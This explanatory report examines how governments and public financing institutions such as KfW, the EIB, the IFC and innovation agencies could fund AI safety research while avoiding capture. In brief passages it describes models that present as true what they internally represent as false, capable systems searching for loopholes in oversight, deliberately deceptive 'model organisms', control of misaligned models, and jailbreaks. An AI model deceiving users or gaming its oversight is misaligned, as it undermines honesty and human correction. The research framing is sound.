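# Public financing of AI safety research and development, and how to keep it independent

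## Public financing institutions and AI safety work: the basic concepts

Public financing of AI safety means that governments, or institutions that governments own or back, pay for research and development intended to prevent AI systems from causing serious harm. This work ranges from mathematical research to building whole AI systems. Governments, charities and frontier developers (the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models) each pay for part of it.

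Governments have set aside little money for AI safety work compared with what their financing institutions handle. Agence Française de Développement's *Public Development Banks* (2025), a reference book on the sector, counts 536 development banks in 155 countries, with assets of about $23 trillion and yearly financing equal to a tenth of world investment. The UK's AI Security Institute runs the Alignment Project, an international research fund with a little over £27 million. Whether development banks could pay for safety work, and keep companies and politicians from distorting it, depends on how each bank gets its money and on what the work can earn.

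### The institutions and their money

A public financing institution is owned or backed by a state and makes loans, investments, guarantees or grants for a public purpose. An institution that borrows needs repayments to service its debts, so it looks for projects with revenue. One funded from the state budget can give money away, but the legislature can end its funding in the next budget.

An innovation agency funds research and the early development of new technology. Most of its money comes from the government's annual budget, and it gives out most of this money as grants, which recipients do not have to repay. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency is an example.

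A national development bank lends to firms, towns and public projects, mostly in its own country. The government usually supplies the starting capital. The bank then borrows on capital markets, often with a public guarantee, to fund its loans. Germany's KfW, France's Bpifrance and Italy's Cassa Depositi e Prestiti work this way. CETEx's *Private capital mobilisation for climate action by European PFIs* (2026) describes such institutions as "central delivery arms of national climate and industrial strategies".

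A multilateral development bank, such as the World Bank, is owned by several countries. They contribute capital, and the bank issues bonds backed by that capital to fund its loans. Borrowers repay the loans, often with a guarantee from their own government. Finance in Common (2026), the network of public development banks, notes that most countries hold shares in multilateral development banks and also run national ones. A government can therefore often choose between the two.

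A development finance institution lends to private companies in poorer countries and buys shares in them. It expects the loans to be repaid with interest and hopes to sell the shares at a profit. Its money comes from state capital, past profits and borrowing. The International Finance Corporation (IFC), the World Bank's private-sector arm, does this on behalf of many governments.

A state venture fund uses capital from the state budget or a state bank to buy shares in young companies. The companies do not have to repay this money. The fund recovers it only by selling its shares, and relies on a few large successes to cover its losses on the many companies that fail.

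A sovereign wealth fund invests a state's savings, often from oil and gas or from trade surpluses, in shares, bonds and property around the world. The state counts on that capital for later spending, so the fund has to preserve it and earn a return. Research grants would conflict with that purpose.

Finally, some government institutes award grants themselves. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) describes the early British, American and Japanese institutes as technical government bodies with no regulatory powers. At that time, the British institute had a budget of £100 million until 2030, and the American institute had $10 million for 2024/25. The British institute's Alignment Project offers researchers up to £1 million each, and more in some cases, with no return expected. Its backers include public bodies in Canada and Australia and several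 charities, but also OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services, which have a commercial stake in the results.

Many of these bodies are quasi-public: a state backs them, but they have their own board, balance sheet or legal personality. In Finance in Common's *Joint declaration of all Public Development Banks* (2020), the banks claimed "independent legal status and financial autonomy" while also describing themselves as owned, controlled or supported by governments. Ownership alone does not determine whether a body counts as a public development bank. Private shareholders own all of the Industrial Development Bank of Türkiye, yet Agence Française de Développement counts it as one because the government steers it through funding and support. France's state-owned postal bank does not qualify because it seeks to maximize profit. The Green Climate Fund does not qualify either, because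 it mainly makes grants, and a development bank's main products have to bring money back.

### Safety work, from theorem to product

At the Bletchley summit in November 2023, governments said that the most pressing safety risks come from highly capable general-purpose models, and named deliberate misuse and loss of control as causes. Work to address these risks varies widely in how easily it could be sold.

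Alignment theory is the hardest kind of AI safety work to sell. The Alignment Project defines alignment as developing AI systems that operate according to human goals, without unintended or harmful behaviour. Theorists look for methods of training or oversight with provable guarantees. Andrea Lincoln, a computer scientist who advises the project, favours such guarantees because a solution has to withstand optimisation pressure, meaning a capable system's search for loopholes in the method. A successful project produces a published argument that anyone can use without paying, including the companies that would gain most.

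Interpretability tools are somewhat easier to sell, because a company could license them as software. They let researchers examine the computations inside a model, for instance to check whether it internally represents a statement as false while presenting it to the user as true. However, thorough inspection requires access to the model's parameters, which developers of closed models rarely give to outsiders. The most likely customers are therefore a handful of firms that can also build the tools themselves.

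Evaluation already resembles a service. Evaluators run an AI system through tasks to find out how it behaves and what it can do in areas such as cyberattacks or chemical and biological weapons. Developers, insurers and governments have reasons to pay for such tests, much as companies pay auditors. Evaluation also shares a commercial weakness with auditing, because the firm being tested may choose and pay the evaluator.

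Of the four examples, a safe-by-design model is the closest to an ordinary product. Its makers try to design the system so that it doesn't behave dangerously, rather than follow the usual practice of training a capable model and correcting it afterwards. LawZero, a non-profit founded in 2025 by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is developing one called Scientist AI, and in September 2026 Canada and Germany committed up to C$300 million to it. LawZero (2026) describes a system with no goals of its own that would give evidence-based answers, act as a guardrail on other companies' models and speed up scientific work. Customers would probably pay for each of these uses if the system worked as intended. Scientist AI is also by far the most expensive of the four examples, because LawZero needs dedicated computing infrastructure before it has anything to sell.

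The commercial value of AI safety work is a poor guide to how much harm it prevents. An institution that must recover its money will still tend to fund evaluation companies and finished models over theoretical research on oversight, because it will doubt that the research can earn enough to repay a loan.

### Mandate, additionality and concessional finance

A mandate is the legal or written statement of what an institution may finance, for what purpose and on what terms. A development bank's mandate is usually in its founding law or charter. Agence Française de Développement sorts these mandates into eight categories, among them agriculture, housing, infrastructure, foreign trade and small business. Research is not one of the eight, although there is a "flexible" category for banks with several tasks. Mandate drift is the gradual movement of an institution's spending away from its stated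 purpose.

Additionality is the part of a result that would not have happened without the public money. Under a definition that eleven multilateral banks share, set out in EBRD's *Harmonized Framework* (2018), their support for private business should contribute something beyond what the market offers and should not crowd out private finance. The IFC's charter, quoted in World Bank Independent Evaluation Group's *International Finance Corporation Additionality in Middle-Income Countries*, has an older and blunter rule that forbids any financing for which the IFC believes that "sufficient private capital could be obtained on reasonable terms".

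Applying the additionality rule means judging what would have happened otherwise. Polity's *What to Do When You Can’t Prove DFI Additionality* says the claim is usually that the project would not have happened as it did without the institution's support. In 2020, for example, the IFC could offer a Pakistani wind project a 13-year loan that the local market would not readily have supplied. The IFC also claimed additionality for its loan to an Albanian property developer, but the World Bank Independent Evaluation Group found that local banks were already lending at competitive prices for up to ten years. Additionality can also change over time, because in several countries other lenders followed the IFC's example and began to offer similar terms. ECG's *Additionality* (2020), a review of the banks' practice, found no single consistent definition of the concept, though all the banks accepted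 the idea of going "beyond the market".

For safety work, the same test would be whether a frontier developer was going to pay for the research anyway. If so, a grant adds nothing to safety and frees the company's money for other uses.

Concessional finance is money provided on easier terms than the market's, such as low interest, long maturity or no repayment at all. Lenders measure the concession by its grant element, which is the face value of the loan minus the present value of all repayments, as a share of the face value. A pure grant has a grant element of 100 percent. For example, suppose a £100 million loan falls due in one sum after ten years and future payments are discounted at 5 percent a year. With no interest, the repayment is worth about £61 million today, so the grant element is 39 percent. If the borrower pays 2 percent interest each year, the repayments are worth about £77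 million and the grant element falls to 23 percent. According to *Mapping 500+ Development Banks*, the OECD's committee of aid donors has set the threshold for a concessional loan at 25 percent, while the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank use 35 percent when they assess a country's debts. Under either threshold, only the interest-free loan in this example counts as concessional.

### Capture

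Money that is easy to get attracts people who want to direct it, and economists have long had an account of how they succeed. In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), Stigler argued that industries as a rule acquire the regulation they live under, and that it operates mainly for their benefit. He held that firms seek four things from the state: cash, barriers against new competitors, help against rival products, and fixed prices. He inferred influence from who gained and who lost. In the early 1930s, for example, American states set looser weight limits on trucks where farmers owned many of them, where roads were good, and where long rail journeys made trucks less of a threat to the railways. These factors accounted for about half of the variation between states in the limits for four-wheeled trucks.

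Stigler's remarks on cash subsidies are the most relevant to a research fund. He observed that newcomers will take part of a subsidy unless the existing recipients can limit who else qualifies. American universities were then receiving more than $3 billion a year in federal money, and he expected the leading universities' share to shrink because they had found no way to exclude other claimants. AI has only a few frontier developers, and if a fund's rules required something that only they possess, none of the subsidy would go to newcomers.

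Carrigan and Coglianese note in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”* that Stigler's article never used the phrase "regulatory capture", although readers have associated the idea with it ever since. A fiftieth-anniversary assessment in ProMarket puts overclaiming first among the article's weaknesses. Its method of searching for winners is also a flawed way to judge a fund, because every public decision leaves somebody better off and the search will always find some.

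Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, define capture as an industry, by its own intent and action, consistently or repeatedly turning regulation away from the public interest and toward its own. A critic who alleges capture must therefore say what the public interest required, in terms that others could refute. The critic must also show that policy moved away from that standard in the industry's favour, and that the industry deliberately caused an appreciable part of the move. Showing that the industry had a motive or benefited is not enough. An industry can also benefit from bureaucratic drift, coincidence, a mistake, or a policy that serves the public well.

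One classic case fails this test. In 1927 the US Federal Radio Commission refused to widen the broadcast band, and later writers blamed established broadcasters who wanted to keep rivals out. Moss and Carpenter report in *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention* that a re-examination of the record found essentially no evidence of improper pressure, and that listeners and radio manufacturers had also supported the decision.

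Carpenter and Moss concede that the strict test will miss some real cases. Cultural capture, in which officials absorb an industry's worldview until they sincerely believe that its agenda serves the public, leaves little evidence of intent. The risk is plausible in AI, where public bodies depend on developers for access and expertise. Araujo and colleagues report the criticism that the safety institutes' closeness to industry, though productive, might affect their impartiality. But such dependence can be honest, and in a complicated field, relying on the industry's information may serve the public better than either a ban or no rules at all.

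Capture also comes in degrees. Moss and Carpenter start with a policy that would be worth having without capture, meaning that its benefits exceed its costs by at least some minimum amount. Capture is strong if the resulting loss reduces the net benefit below that minimum, and weak if the policy is still worth having despite the loss. They write about regulation, but the same reasoning applies to a fund. Proof of some capture is a reason to repair the fund, but it is a reason to close it only if the loss is so large that the fund is no longer worth having.

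Political capture, the steering of a public body toward the interests of those in government, is harder to identify, because governments are entitled to steer public bodies. Agence Française de Développement lists political capture among the failures that can undo a development bank's good effects, but it also defines such a bank partly by government control of its strategy. Identifying capture therefore requires a standard to judge the body against and a judgement of what it would otherwise have done, a difficulty that Engstrom (2013) finds in every argument about capture. Carpenter, writing in ProMarket, suggests the intent of the statute as one measure of the public interest. For a fund, the equivalent is its mandate. A legislature that openly rewrites the mandate is engaged in ordinary politics, whereas a minister who leaves it in place and presses the fund to favour a home region is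 attempting capture. The influence of politicians can be separated from that of firms in practice. A study of American mine-safety enforcement, which Moss and Carpenter cite, found that political appointees had a measurable effect beyond the industry's.

Suppose a fund awards its largest interpretability grant to a frontier developer. If the company argued for the topic in an open consultation and independent reviewers agreed, that was ordinary influence. If the reviewers overrated the proposal, they made an honest error. A finding of industry capture would require evidence that the company had worked to shape the call for proposals so that better projects could not qualify. Evidence that a minister had pushed the grant through to secure a data centre would point to political capture. Because the grant looks the same in all of these cases, distinguishing them requires a record of how the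 fund reached its decision.

### The incentives of the payer

Safety work that no customer will buy needs a funder that does not depend on sales. Governments have the most money of any such funder, but they also have their own interests. According to BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*, LawZero has said that it chose a non-profit structure to be "insulated from market and government pressures". It now relies on those two governments for a large commitment. The ministers who announced the money spoke openly about what they hoped to gain. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, spoke of sovereign capacity and of AI built "on Canadian terms", his colleague Mélanie Joly of good jobs, and Germany's digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, of technological sovereignty.

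None of this is evidence of capture, since a safer AI system could serve all those aims and democratic governments are supposed to pursue national interests. But the aims can conflict with safety, for instance when the strongest research team works abroad, or when a finding would embarrass a domestic company that the same ministry promotes. Public money frees researchers from having to please customers, but they still depend on ministers to keep funding them.

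## Deciding whether public money is needed

Before a finance ministry considers which institution should spend public money on safety work, it will want to know which work lacks funding, why private funders have not paid for it, and how much more of it public money would produce. A proposal can fail on any of these questions. Some research lacks funding because it has little promise. Private funders would pay for some other research if the law required it, and a legal requirement may then be cheaper than public funding. A grant for work that a company had already planned produces no additional work.

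### The public-good argument

Economists call something a public good when one person's use doesn't leave less for others and it's hard to exclude people who haven't paid. A published method for overseeing AI systems nearly fits this definition. Suppose a developer could produce such a method for $10 million and would gain $4 million from it, while three rivals would each gain $4 million by reading the paper. The research is worth $16 million to the industry, before counting any benefit to the public, but the developer would lose $6 million by paying for it alone.

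In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) argues that AI safety research is prone to underinvestment because its results spread easily and much of its cost comes at the start. Trout doesn't extend the argument to all safety work. Developers have put a lot of effort into reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, and it remains central to their products. The shortfall should be largest in exploratory research, such as attempts to build systems that are safe by design.

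The need for public money also depends on the type of accident. A chatbot that invents facts is little use to a bank, so the company that fixes this fault will gain customers. Catastrophes are rare and uncertain, and preventing one gives a company no reliable advantage over its competitors. Start-ups under pressure to show investors rapid growth have even less reason to spend money on preventing catastrophes.

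As evidence of neglect, Trout cites press reports that companies rushed their tests for dangerous capabilities, and OpenAI's decision to disband its team working on controlling superhuman AI. In a survey of machine-learning experts, 70 percent said safety research should get more or much more priority. When the question included biased decisions among its examples of safety research, fewer people chose "much more", which Trout takes as a sign that catastrophic risks are especially neglected. None of this evidence measures spending, and experts in most fields would like more research. Trout works for an AI insurance company and recommends an insurance mandate, although the company did not fund the article.

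### A model of safety spending for profit

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) uses game theory to work out when profit is enough to make companies spend on safety. The model has one AI provider and at least two competing firms that use its system, such as travel agencies with a customer-service chatbot. The AI lowers each firm's costs but sometimes causes accidents, such as bad legal advice about a cancelled booking, which damage the firm's reputation or bring penalties. The provider and the firms can all reduce accidents by collecting more data for safety training. The provider first decides how much data to collect, then bargains with each firm over a fee. Each firm then decides how much data to add, and then how much to produce.

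A firm's cost for each unit it sells, before the provider's fee, is

a + b / (k + n^ρ)^β

Here a is the cost with a perfectly trained system, and b is the extra cost when nobody does additional safety training. The firm's own safety data is k and the provider's is n. The exponent ρ lies between 0 and 1, because the provider's general data suits a firm's task less well than the firm's own. The exponent β determines how quickly more data reduces accidents. In the main version of the model, the provider bears no direct cost from accidents, but it invests in safety because firms will pay a higher fee for a safer system.

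Under these assumptions, profit alone can produce a good deal of safety spending. Firms spend more when accidents are costlier, when the market is larger and when data is cheaper. Competition gives them another reason to spend, because a firm with fewer accidents has lower costs and can take sales from its rivals. As a result, firms spend more than would maximise the industry's total profit. With enough firms selling similar products, they even spend more than would maximise "market welfare", which Tsoy defines as profits plus the benefit consumers get from what they buy. On the model's scale of product similarity, which runs from 0 to 1, this takes three firms at 0.9 and eight at 0.5. But stronger competition also reduces profits, which can lower total safety spending.

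The provider is more likely to spend too little. Its data makes the system safer for every firm, but it bargains with each firm separately and keeps only part of the gain. The firms would together be willing to pay for more, but separate negotiations don't produce that payment. When firms pay a flat subscription and still do some safety work themselves, the provider's investment equals the industry's optimum multiplied by φ^(1/(1−ρ)), where φ is the share of the gain that the provider keeps. If φ and ρ are both one half, the provider invests a quarter of the optimum.

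Tsoy then compares ways to increase safety spending. Audits that enforce a minimum level of safety, and higher fines for accidents, don't require a subsidy budget. But they reduce profits, so firms may adopt AI more slowly and the provider may leave the market. Subsidies increase both safety spending and profits. They cost the government money, but it could recover part of that by taxing the companies.

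The effect of a subsidy also depends on who receives it. Each firm in the model has a target level of safety and makes up whatever the provider doesn't supply. Suppose the target is 10 units and the provider supplies 4, so the firm adds 6. If a subsidy raises the provider's contribution to 7, the firm adds only 3 and the total is still 10. The firm saves money, but its customers are no safer. A subsidy to the firm would increase safety because cheaper data raises its target, whereas a subsidy to the provider does so only once the firms have stopped spending on safety themselves.

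The model offers a reasonable argument against subsidising safety tests for a travel agency's chatbot, but it is much less relevant to research into loss of control. Tsoy excludes catastrophic risk and considers only lesser errors that more training data can reduce. The main version also has a single provider, so no rival developer can copy its research, and its measure of welfare omits direct harm to consumers from accidents. The case for public money to prevent catastrophes therefore rests mainly on the public-good argument.

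### What companies study

Companies already pay for safety research, and a public fund that ignored this could duplicate their work. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) covers 80 papers on safe AI development that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. Of these, 39 percent were on better use of human feedback, 24 percent on mechanistic interpretability, 13 percent on robustness to unusual inputs and 11 percent on safety evaluations. Two papers were on safety by design and one was on "model organisms", in which researchers deliberately produce deception or other bad behaviour in a model to test remedies. The companies had published nothing on risks from interactions between AI systems, or on controlling a model that may be misaligned.

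Delaney and colleagues also considered whether companies would later have reason to do more in each area because the work would improve their reputation, help them comply with regulation or make their products more useful. Work on human feedback can bring these benefits, for example by making chatbots less likely to offend users. The incentives looked weak for safety by design, model organisms and interactions between AI systems, and Delaney and colleagues suggested that these areas might progress slowly without outside funding.

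The count ends in July 2024, and company research may have changed considerably since then. Work on controlling misaligned models had barely begun at that time, so the lack of papers on it is weak evidence about what companies do in 2026. Papers are also an imperfect measure of effort, because companies may keep results private to protect a commercial advantage or to avoid helping attackers, and one paper from a small project counts as much as one from a large project. Delaney and colleagues did not assess how promising each area was, so a neglected area is not necessarily worth funding. A ministry would learn more by asking companies for their current staff and computing budgets in each area.

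### Spending on safety and on AI as a whole

Public data on safety spending are scarce. In *When AI Policy is Handcuffed, Spend on Alignment* (March 2025), Fox estimated that companies, governments, universities and civil society together spent less than $400 million a year on alignment. Fox defined alignment broadly, to include control of AI systems and resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training. Fox started with an earlier figure of at most $176 million a year for philanthropy, industry and academia, and added $100 million for government safety institutes. The remaining $124 million, almost a third of the total, is a margin for error. Fox gives no separate figure for companies. The total is also out of date, because Canada and Germany have since committed up to C$300 million to LawZero alone.

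Even $400 million would have been only 0.3 percent of the $131.5 billion that venture capitalists invested in AI start-ups in 2024. Governments also spend much less than companies on AI in general. According to *Federal R&D Funding Matters for U.S. AI Leadership*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, the US government spent roughly $3.3 billion on non-defence AI research in the 2025 fiscal year. Private investment in American AI exceeded $109 billion in 2024. In 2021, a national commission called on the government to raise its spending to $16 billion a year by 2025. These American figures cover all AI, so they don't show how much went to safety.

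Alignment theory would be a small part of AI spending even if every good project had funding, because data centres cost far more than mathematicians. A small share of spending therefore doesn't prove a shortfall. The think tank CNAS (2025) argues that commercial incentives alone will leave some kinds of research underfunded, but that doesn't establish how much a government should add.

Fox expects even modest increases to achieve a lot because current spending is so low. Fox proposes a Global Alignment Fund, to which the 11 countries that had set up or promised AI safety institutes could contribute 1 percent of their public research budgets. These countries have a combined GDP of about $60 trillion. If they spend an average of 3 percent of it on research, and governments pay for a fifth of that, their public research budgets total $360 billion. One percent would be $3.6 billion a year, nine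 times Fox's upper estimate of what the world was spending.

### The break-even calculation

Forecasts of the benefits of safety research are too uncertain for an ordinary cost-benefit analysis. Break-even analysis instead starts from the cost and works out how much a programme would have to achieve to be worth it. Researchers at RAND, an American research institute, have applied this method to a major national investment in trustworthy AI. According to Society Speaks' *Feitscontrole van een groot nationaal onderzoeks- en ontwikkelingsinvestering in betrouwbaarheid* (2026), they examined whether it could be worthwhile under various plausible assumptions about AI's risks, benefits and costs.

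In its simplest form, the calculation for a programme meant to prevent a catastrophe is

required fall in probability = cost of the programme / loss from the catastrophe

Suppose a programme costs $10 billion and the catastrophe it aims to prevent would cause $1 trillion of damage. The programme breaks even if it lowers the probability of catastrophe by one percentage point. If the damage would be $10 trillion, a tenth of a percentage point is enough. If companies would have paid for half of the research anyway, the other half has to achieve the whole reduction.

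The starting probability matters too. To justify the programme, someone who puts the risk of the $1 trillion catastrophe at 10 percent has to believe that it would remove at least a tenth of that risk. Someone who puts the risk at 0.5 percent should reject the programme, because even removing the risk entirely would save only $5 billion on average. The formula can't establish whether research would reduce the risk at all, and people who agree on every other number may still disagree about that.

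A programme could also pay for itself by preventing smaller accidents. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, another RAND publication, Jackson (2026) argues that damaging AI accidents may become a normal part of life, and that a country should judge AI by its benefits minus the cost of those accidents. Jackson cites scenarios in which a single accident costs from millions of dollars to billions or more. Preventing ten accidents of $1 billion each would cover the cost of a $10 billion programme. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) argues that unreliable systems reduce the beneficial uses of AI, so a programme that made them more reliable could also pay off through wider use. However, companies have commercial reasons to prevent common accidents and make their products reliable, so a ministry should credit the programme only with improvements that companies wouldn't have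 made themselves.

### Objections to public funding

Skilled researchers may be scarcer than money. If their number is fixed in the short term, a sudden increase in grants will mostly raise their pay or move them between employers. The field is young. Trout dates serious work on mechanistic interpretability to about 2020, and on tests for dangerous capabilities to 2024. This is a good reason to doubt that the field could absorb a ninefold increase in funding at once, but a weaker objection to steady growth, because a fund can pay for doctoral training and for researchers to move from neighbouring fields. Some of the work can also be done outside frontier developers. Delaney and colleagues note, for example, that academics can improve interpretability techniques without access to the largest models.

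Public money could also displace private money, as the provider's subsidy did in Tsoy's model. ARI, an American advocacy group that supports federal funding of AI assurance, reports that research funding from the US National Institutes of Health increased the number of biotechnology patents without crowding out private investment. But drug companies can build on public research and sell the patented result, while a safety method may lead to no product. Public money won't attract private investment in such a method, though there is also little private money to displace. The risk of displacement is greatest when a fund pays a frontier developer for work that improves its own products.

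Safety research can also speed up progress towards more capable AI. RLHF, for example, began as a safety technique but also made models more helpful to users. Delaney and colleagues see no clear boundary between safety research and capabilities research. If faster progress makes AI more dangerous, a public fund for safety research could do harm. The fund can reduce this risk by favouring work with little commercial use, which is also the work companies are least likely to pay for. But nobody can foresee every use of a result, so the fund's mandate will also need to limit what counts as safety work.

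Finally, regulation may achieve more per pound than grants. An audit requirement makes companies pay for most of the safety work themselves, and Tsoy's results favour this approach for ordinary accidents if the government can enforce it. Fines are less effective against catastrophes, because a company cannot pay more than it owns. Trout would therefore require frontier developers to insure against catastrophic risks. Insurers would set minimum safety standards, and a single mutual insurer, owned by the developers, could fund research that benefits all of them.

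American nuclear operators built a similar system, but only after the serious accident at Three Mile Island in 1979. Their joint institute inspects power plants, and its findings affect the premiums the operators pay to their mutual insurer. The system still depends on a federal regulator that can revoke the operators' licences.

Rules and insurance also leave a gap in exploratory research. A regulator cannot require companies to use a method that nobody has invented. Trout acknowledges that insurers won't pay for speculative new ways of building AI that are unrelated to the products they insure, and considers public grants essential for exploratory research. Fox argues that research funding is easier to agree on politically than regulation because it is relatively cheap, is hard to make partisan and needs little public support. But the grants would be a bad deal if governments used them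 as an excuse to delay rules that could prevent ordinary accidents more cheaply.

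## Choosing the institution

Most institutions that governments already own expect repayment or profit, which exploratory safety research will probably never provide. A finance ministry can compare the candidates by asking of each whether its charter allows it to fund work that earns nothing, whether its staff can judge the science, how fast it can act, and who can give it orders.

Innovation agencies and government research institutes are best suited to exploratory research, because they make grants and employ technical people. Development banks have far more money, but they are better suited to funding evaluation companies and computing equipment than theory.

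### Three ways to invest a state's money

In *Investors, Financiers, and Entrepreneurs*, the legal scholar Omarova divides state investment bodies into sovereign wealth funds, development banks and state holding companies. Her main examples are Norway's oil fund as an investor, Germany's KfW as a financier and Singapore's Temasek as an entrepreneur. She chose them as successes, and she writes about industrial policy, meaning government efforts to build up chosen industries. But her central point, that the way an institution raises its money limits what it can spend the money on, also applies to safety work.

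Norway's fund holds the state's income from oil and gas, and was worth about $2.2 trillion by 2026. The finance ministry pays the income into an account at the central bank, and a unit of the bank invests it abroad, mostly in shares, under the ministry's guidelines. The fund has no debts, so no lender can press it for quick returns. But it still has to invest for profit, so it can't make research grants.

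Norway does spend the fund's earnings on public purposes, through the national budget. A fiscal rule generally limits the government to spending the fund's expected return, and this money covers nearly a fifth of government expenditure. If Norway wanted to pay for alignment theory, parliament could approve the money without changing the fund's mandate.

The fund could do more for safety as a shareholder. It owns almost 1.5 percent of the shares in the world's listed companies. After several years of talks, it persuaded the Italian oil company Eni to end environmentally dangerous onshore operations in the Niger Delta. It could press a listed AI developer about safety testing in the same way. It can also refuse on ethical grounds to hold a company's shares, as it did with General Dynamics over components for nuclear weapons. These steps might change how a developer behaves, but they would not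 fund research.

KfW raises most of its money by selling bonds, which the German government guarantees. It raised about €71 billion on capital markets in 2025, according to its *Responsible banking*. Most of its loans go through other banks, which lend the money on to businesses and households. Omarova warns that the need to pay bondholders can make such a bank turn down useful projects without near-term revenue. She thinks the harm may be less noticeable at KfW than elsewhere, but the constraint remains.

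Singapore set up Temasek in 1974 and gave it shares in 35 state-controlled companies. The finance ministry is its only shareholder, and its portfolio was worth S$434 billion in March 2025. Temasek funds itself through dividends, sales of shares and borrowing. Unlike most sovereign wealth funds, it takes controlling stakes in companies, which Omarova considers especially useful for developing new technology. A body like Temasek could found an AI evaluation company and support it through years of losses, as long as it expected an eventual profit.

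Temasek also gives away some of its earnings. By 2023 it had committed close to S$1 billion to nearly 1,500 social programmes. A holding company could similarly fund alignment theory through a charitable arm, and the grants would depend on the company's profits instead of an annual budget vote. Temasek emphasises that neither Singapore's president nor the finance ministry takes part in its investment decisions, but the president must approve appointments to its board and can reject its budget.

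### The charters of KfW and the European Investment Bank

KfW's legal powers are broader than its usual lending. The *Law Concerning Kreditanstalt für Wiederaufbau* (1948), as amended to 2015, includes innovation, risk capital, education and purely social aims among the bank's tasks. It sets no profit target. KfW's owners cannot take dividends, and any profit goes into the bank's reserves.

The rules on ordinary loans are stricter. Borrowers must offer customary banking security, such as a claim on property, unless KfW's supervisory board approves an unsecured loan. Another financial institution must also take part in a loan for innovation, unless the board allows KfW to lend directly. A non-profit group of mathematicians would have few assets to pledge and would give a commercial bank little reason to take part.

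The German government has two ways around these limits. It can assign KfW an operation in which the state has an interest, even one outside the bank's normal business. KfW can also handle money on someone else's account without its board having to approve direct or unsecured lending. The government could therefore set aside money for safety grants and have KfW pay them out. KfW has done similar work in its programmes for energy-efficient buildings, which draw on the federal budget and combine loans with grants and partial debt relief. But KfW would only administer the safety programme. Its ability to borrow tens of billions of euros would not help, because the grants would produce no income to repay bonds.

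KfW can act quickly when the government wants it to. Its financing more than doubled in the first half of 2020 as it carried out pandemic assistance programmes. It did so by expanding its existing loans and guarantees, which is easier than setting up a research programme in an unfamiliar field.

The government has direct influence over KfW. Seven federal ministers sit on the 37-member supervisory board, and the finance and economy ministers take turns as chair. The two chambers of parliament appoint 14 more members. The others represent banks, industry, trade unions and similar groups, and the law reserves no seat for a scientist. The board can give the bank's managers general instructions, and KfW's *Corporate Governance Report* describes it as the body through which the owners exercise control.

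The European Investment Bank (EIB), owned by the EU's member states, has less freedom to forgo a return. The EU treaties require it to operate on a non-profit basis, but under the bank's *Statute and other treaty provisions* (2025), its interest and charges must cover its debts, expenses and risks, and build up a reserve. It may lend to a company in the production sector only if the company's operating profits will cover the repayments. For other investments, the state concerned may promise to cover the repayments, or the money may come from another source. Each project must also contribute to economic productivity and to the EU's internal market.

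The statute forbids the bank from reducing its interest rates, although a government may pay part of a borrower's interest if EU state aid rules allow it. Civitas, a British think tank, notes that the bank does not make grants, which it leaves to the European Commission.

Suppose a non-profit laboratory in France needs €200 million for a computing cluster to test AI systems. The EIB could lend the money if the French government promised to repay it. At 3 percent interest over ten years, France would pay about €23 million a year, or about €234 million in total. The loan would spread the cost over the cluster's useful life, but French taxpayers would still pay all of it. The laboratory would also have to explain how safety testing raises productivity, perhaps by making businesses more willing to use AI.

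A decision could take several months. The Commission and the government of the country concerned have two months to give their opinions on a direct application. The bank's management committee then examines the proposal, and the board of directors decides. If either the Commission or the management committee objects, the directors must be unanimous to approve the loan. If both object, the directors cannot approve it.

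Ministers from the member states set the EIB's general credit policy, but the statute makes its managers and staff "completely independent" in their duties. No single government can order a loan, but any government can block an investment on its own territory. This arrangement would protect the bank from a minister with a favourite project, but it would not protect a laboratory that had embarrassed its own government.

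Changing the statute would require every member state's agreement, but the existing rules allow some riskier finance. The directors can set special terms for risky operations by a qualified majority, and the ministers can create a subsidiary if they all agree. A subsidiary with its own money and scientific staff might suit safety work better than the bank's main lending business.

It is unclear whether any development bank has yet financed AI safety work specifically. The charters of KfW and the EIB don't mention it, and a bank that lent to an AI company might have paid for some safety work without recording it separately.

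### Evaluation and infrastructure in poorer countries

Development finance institutions work in countries that most AI safety funders overlook. The World Bank's International Finance Corporation (IFC), for example, could back a Kenyan company that tests medical chatbots in Swahili, since tests written in English for wealthier countries may miss faults that matter in Kenya. The IFC could also finance a secure data centre where hospitals and banks run AI systems without exposing their customers' data. An ordinary data centre doesn't make AI safer, though, so the IFC should count only the extra security or the space reserved for testing as safety work.

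The IFC's charter (in Canadian law, the Government of Canada's *Articles of Agreement of the International Finance Corporation*) allows it to finance only productive private enterprise in its member countries, particularly the less developed ones. The IFC must consider the terms that private investors would normally get for similar financing, and it cannot invest in a country whose government objects. IFC's *How to Apply for Financing* adds that a project must be in a developing country and have good prospects of making a profit.

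These rules exclude most of the safety work that lacks funding. Theorists in London and safety engineers in Montreal are in ineligible countries. A Kenyan university group would be in an eligible country but wouldn't make a profit. Even the company testing chatbots might have trouble if it were new. Canada's Trade Commissioner Service's *International Finance Corporation* says that the IFC doesn't fund new ventures outside a limited venture capital programme, which mostly works through intermediaries. The founders would probably have to seek money from a local investment fund backed by the IFC.

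The charter also requires the IFC to consider only economic factors in its decisions. Fewer AI accidents in Kenyan hospitals could count as an economic benefit, but a tiny reduction in the risk of a global catastrophe would be much harder to credit to a single investment.

The World Bank's loans to governments would suit a public testing institute better, since a government can repay from taxes. But a poorer country would then be borrowing to address risks that come largely from companies in richer countries, and its finance minister could reasonably ask for a grant instead.

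### Mission-led banks and scientific judgement

Some economists want state banks to be more ambitious than their charters suggest. *Beyond market failures* (Mazzucato and Penna, 2016) identifies four roles for a state investment bank. It can lend during recessions, when private banks hold back; finance a country's long-term development; provide venture capital to new companies; and direct investment towards a challenge such as climate change.

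These roles are usually justified as a way to correct market failures, such as the underfunding of public goods. Mazzucato and Penna consider this too narrow. They argue that state banks also create and shape markets, as others had argued about public research agencies such as the US military's DARPA. On this view, a bank with a mission to make AI safe would help create a market rather than wait for profitable projects. It might lend to evaluation companies and makers of secure hardware at the same time, so that a new industry could develop around them.

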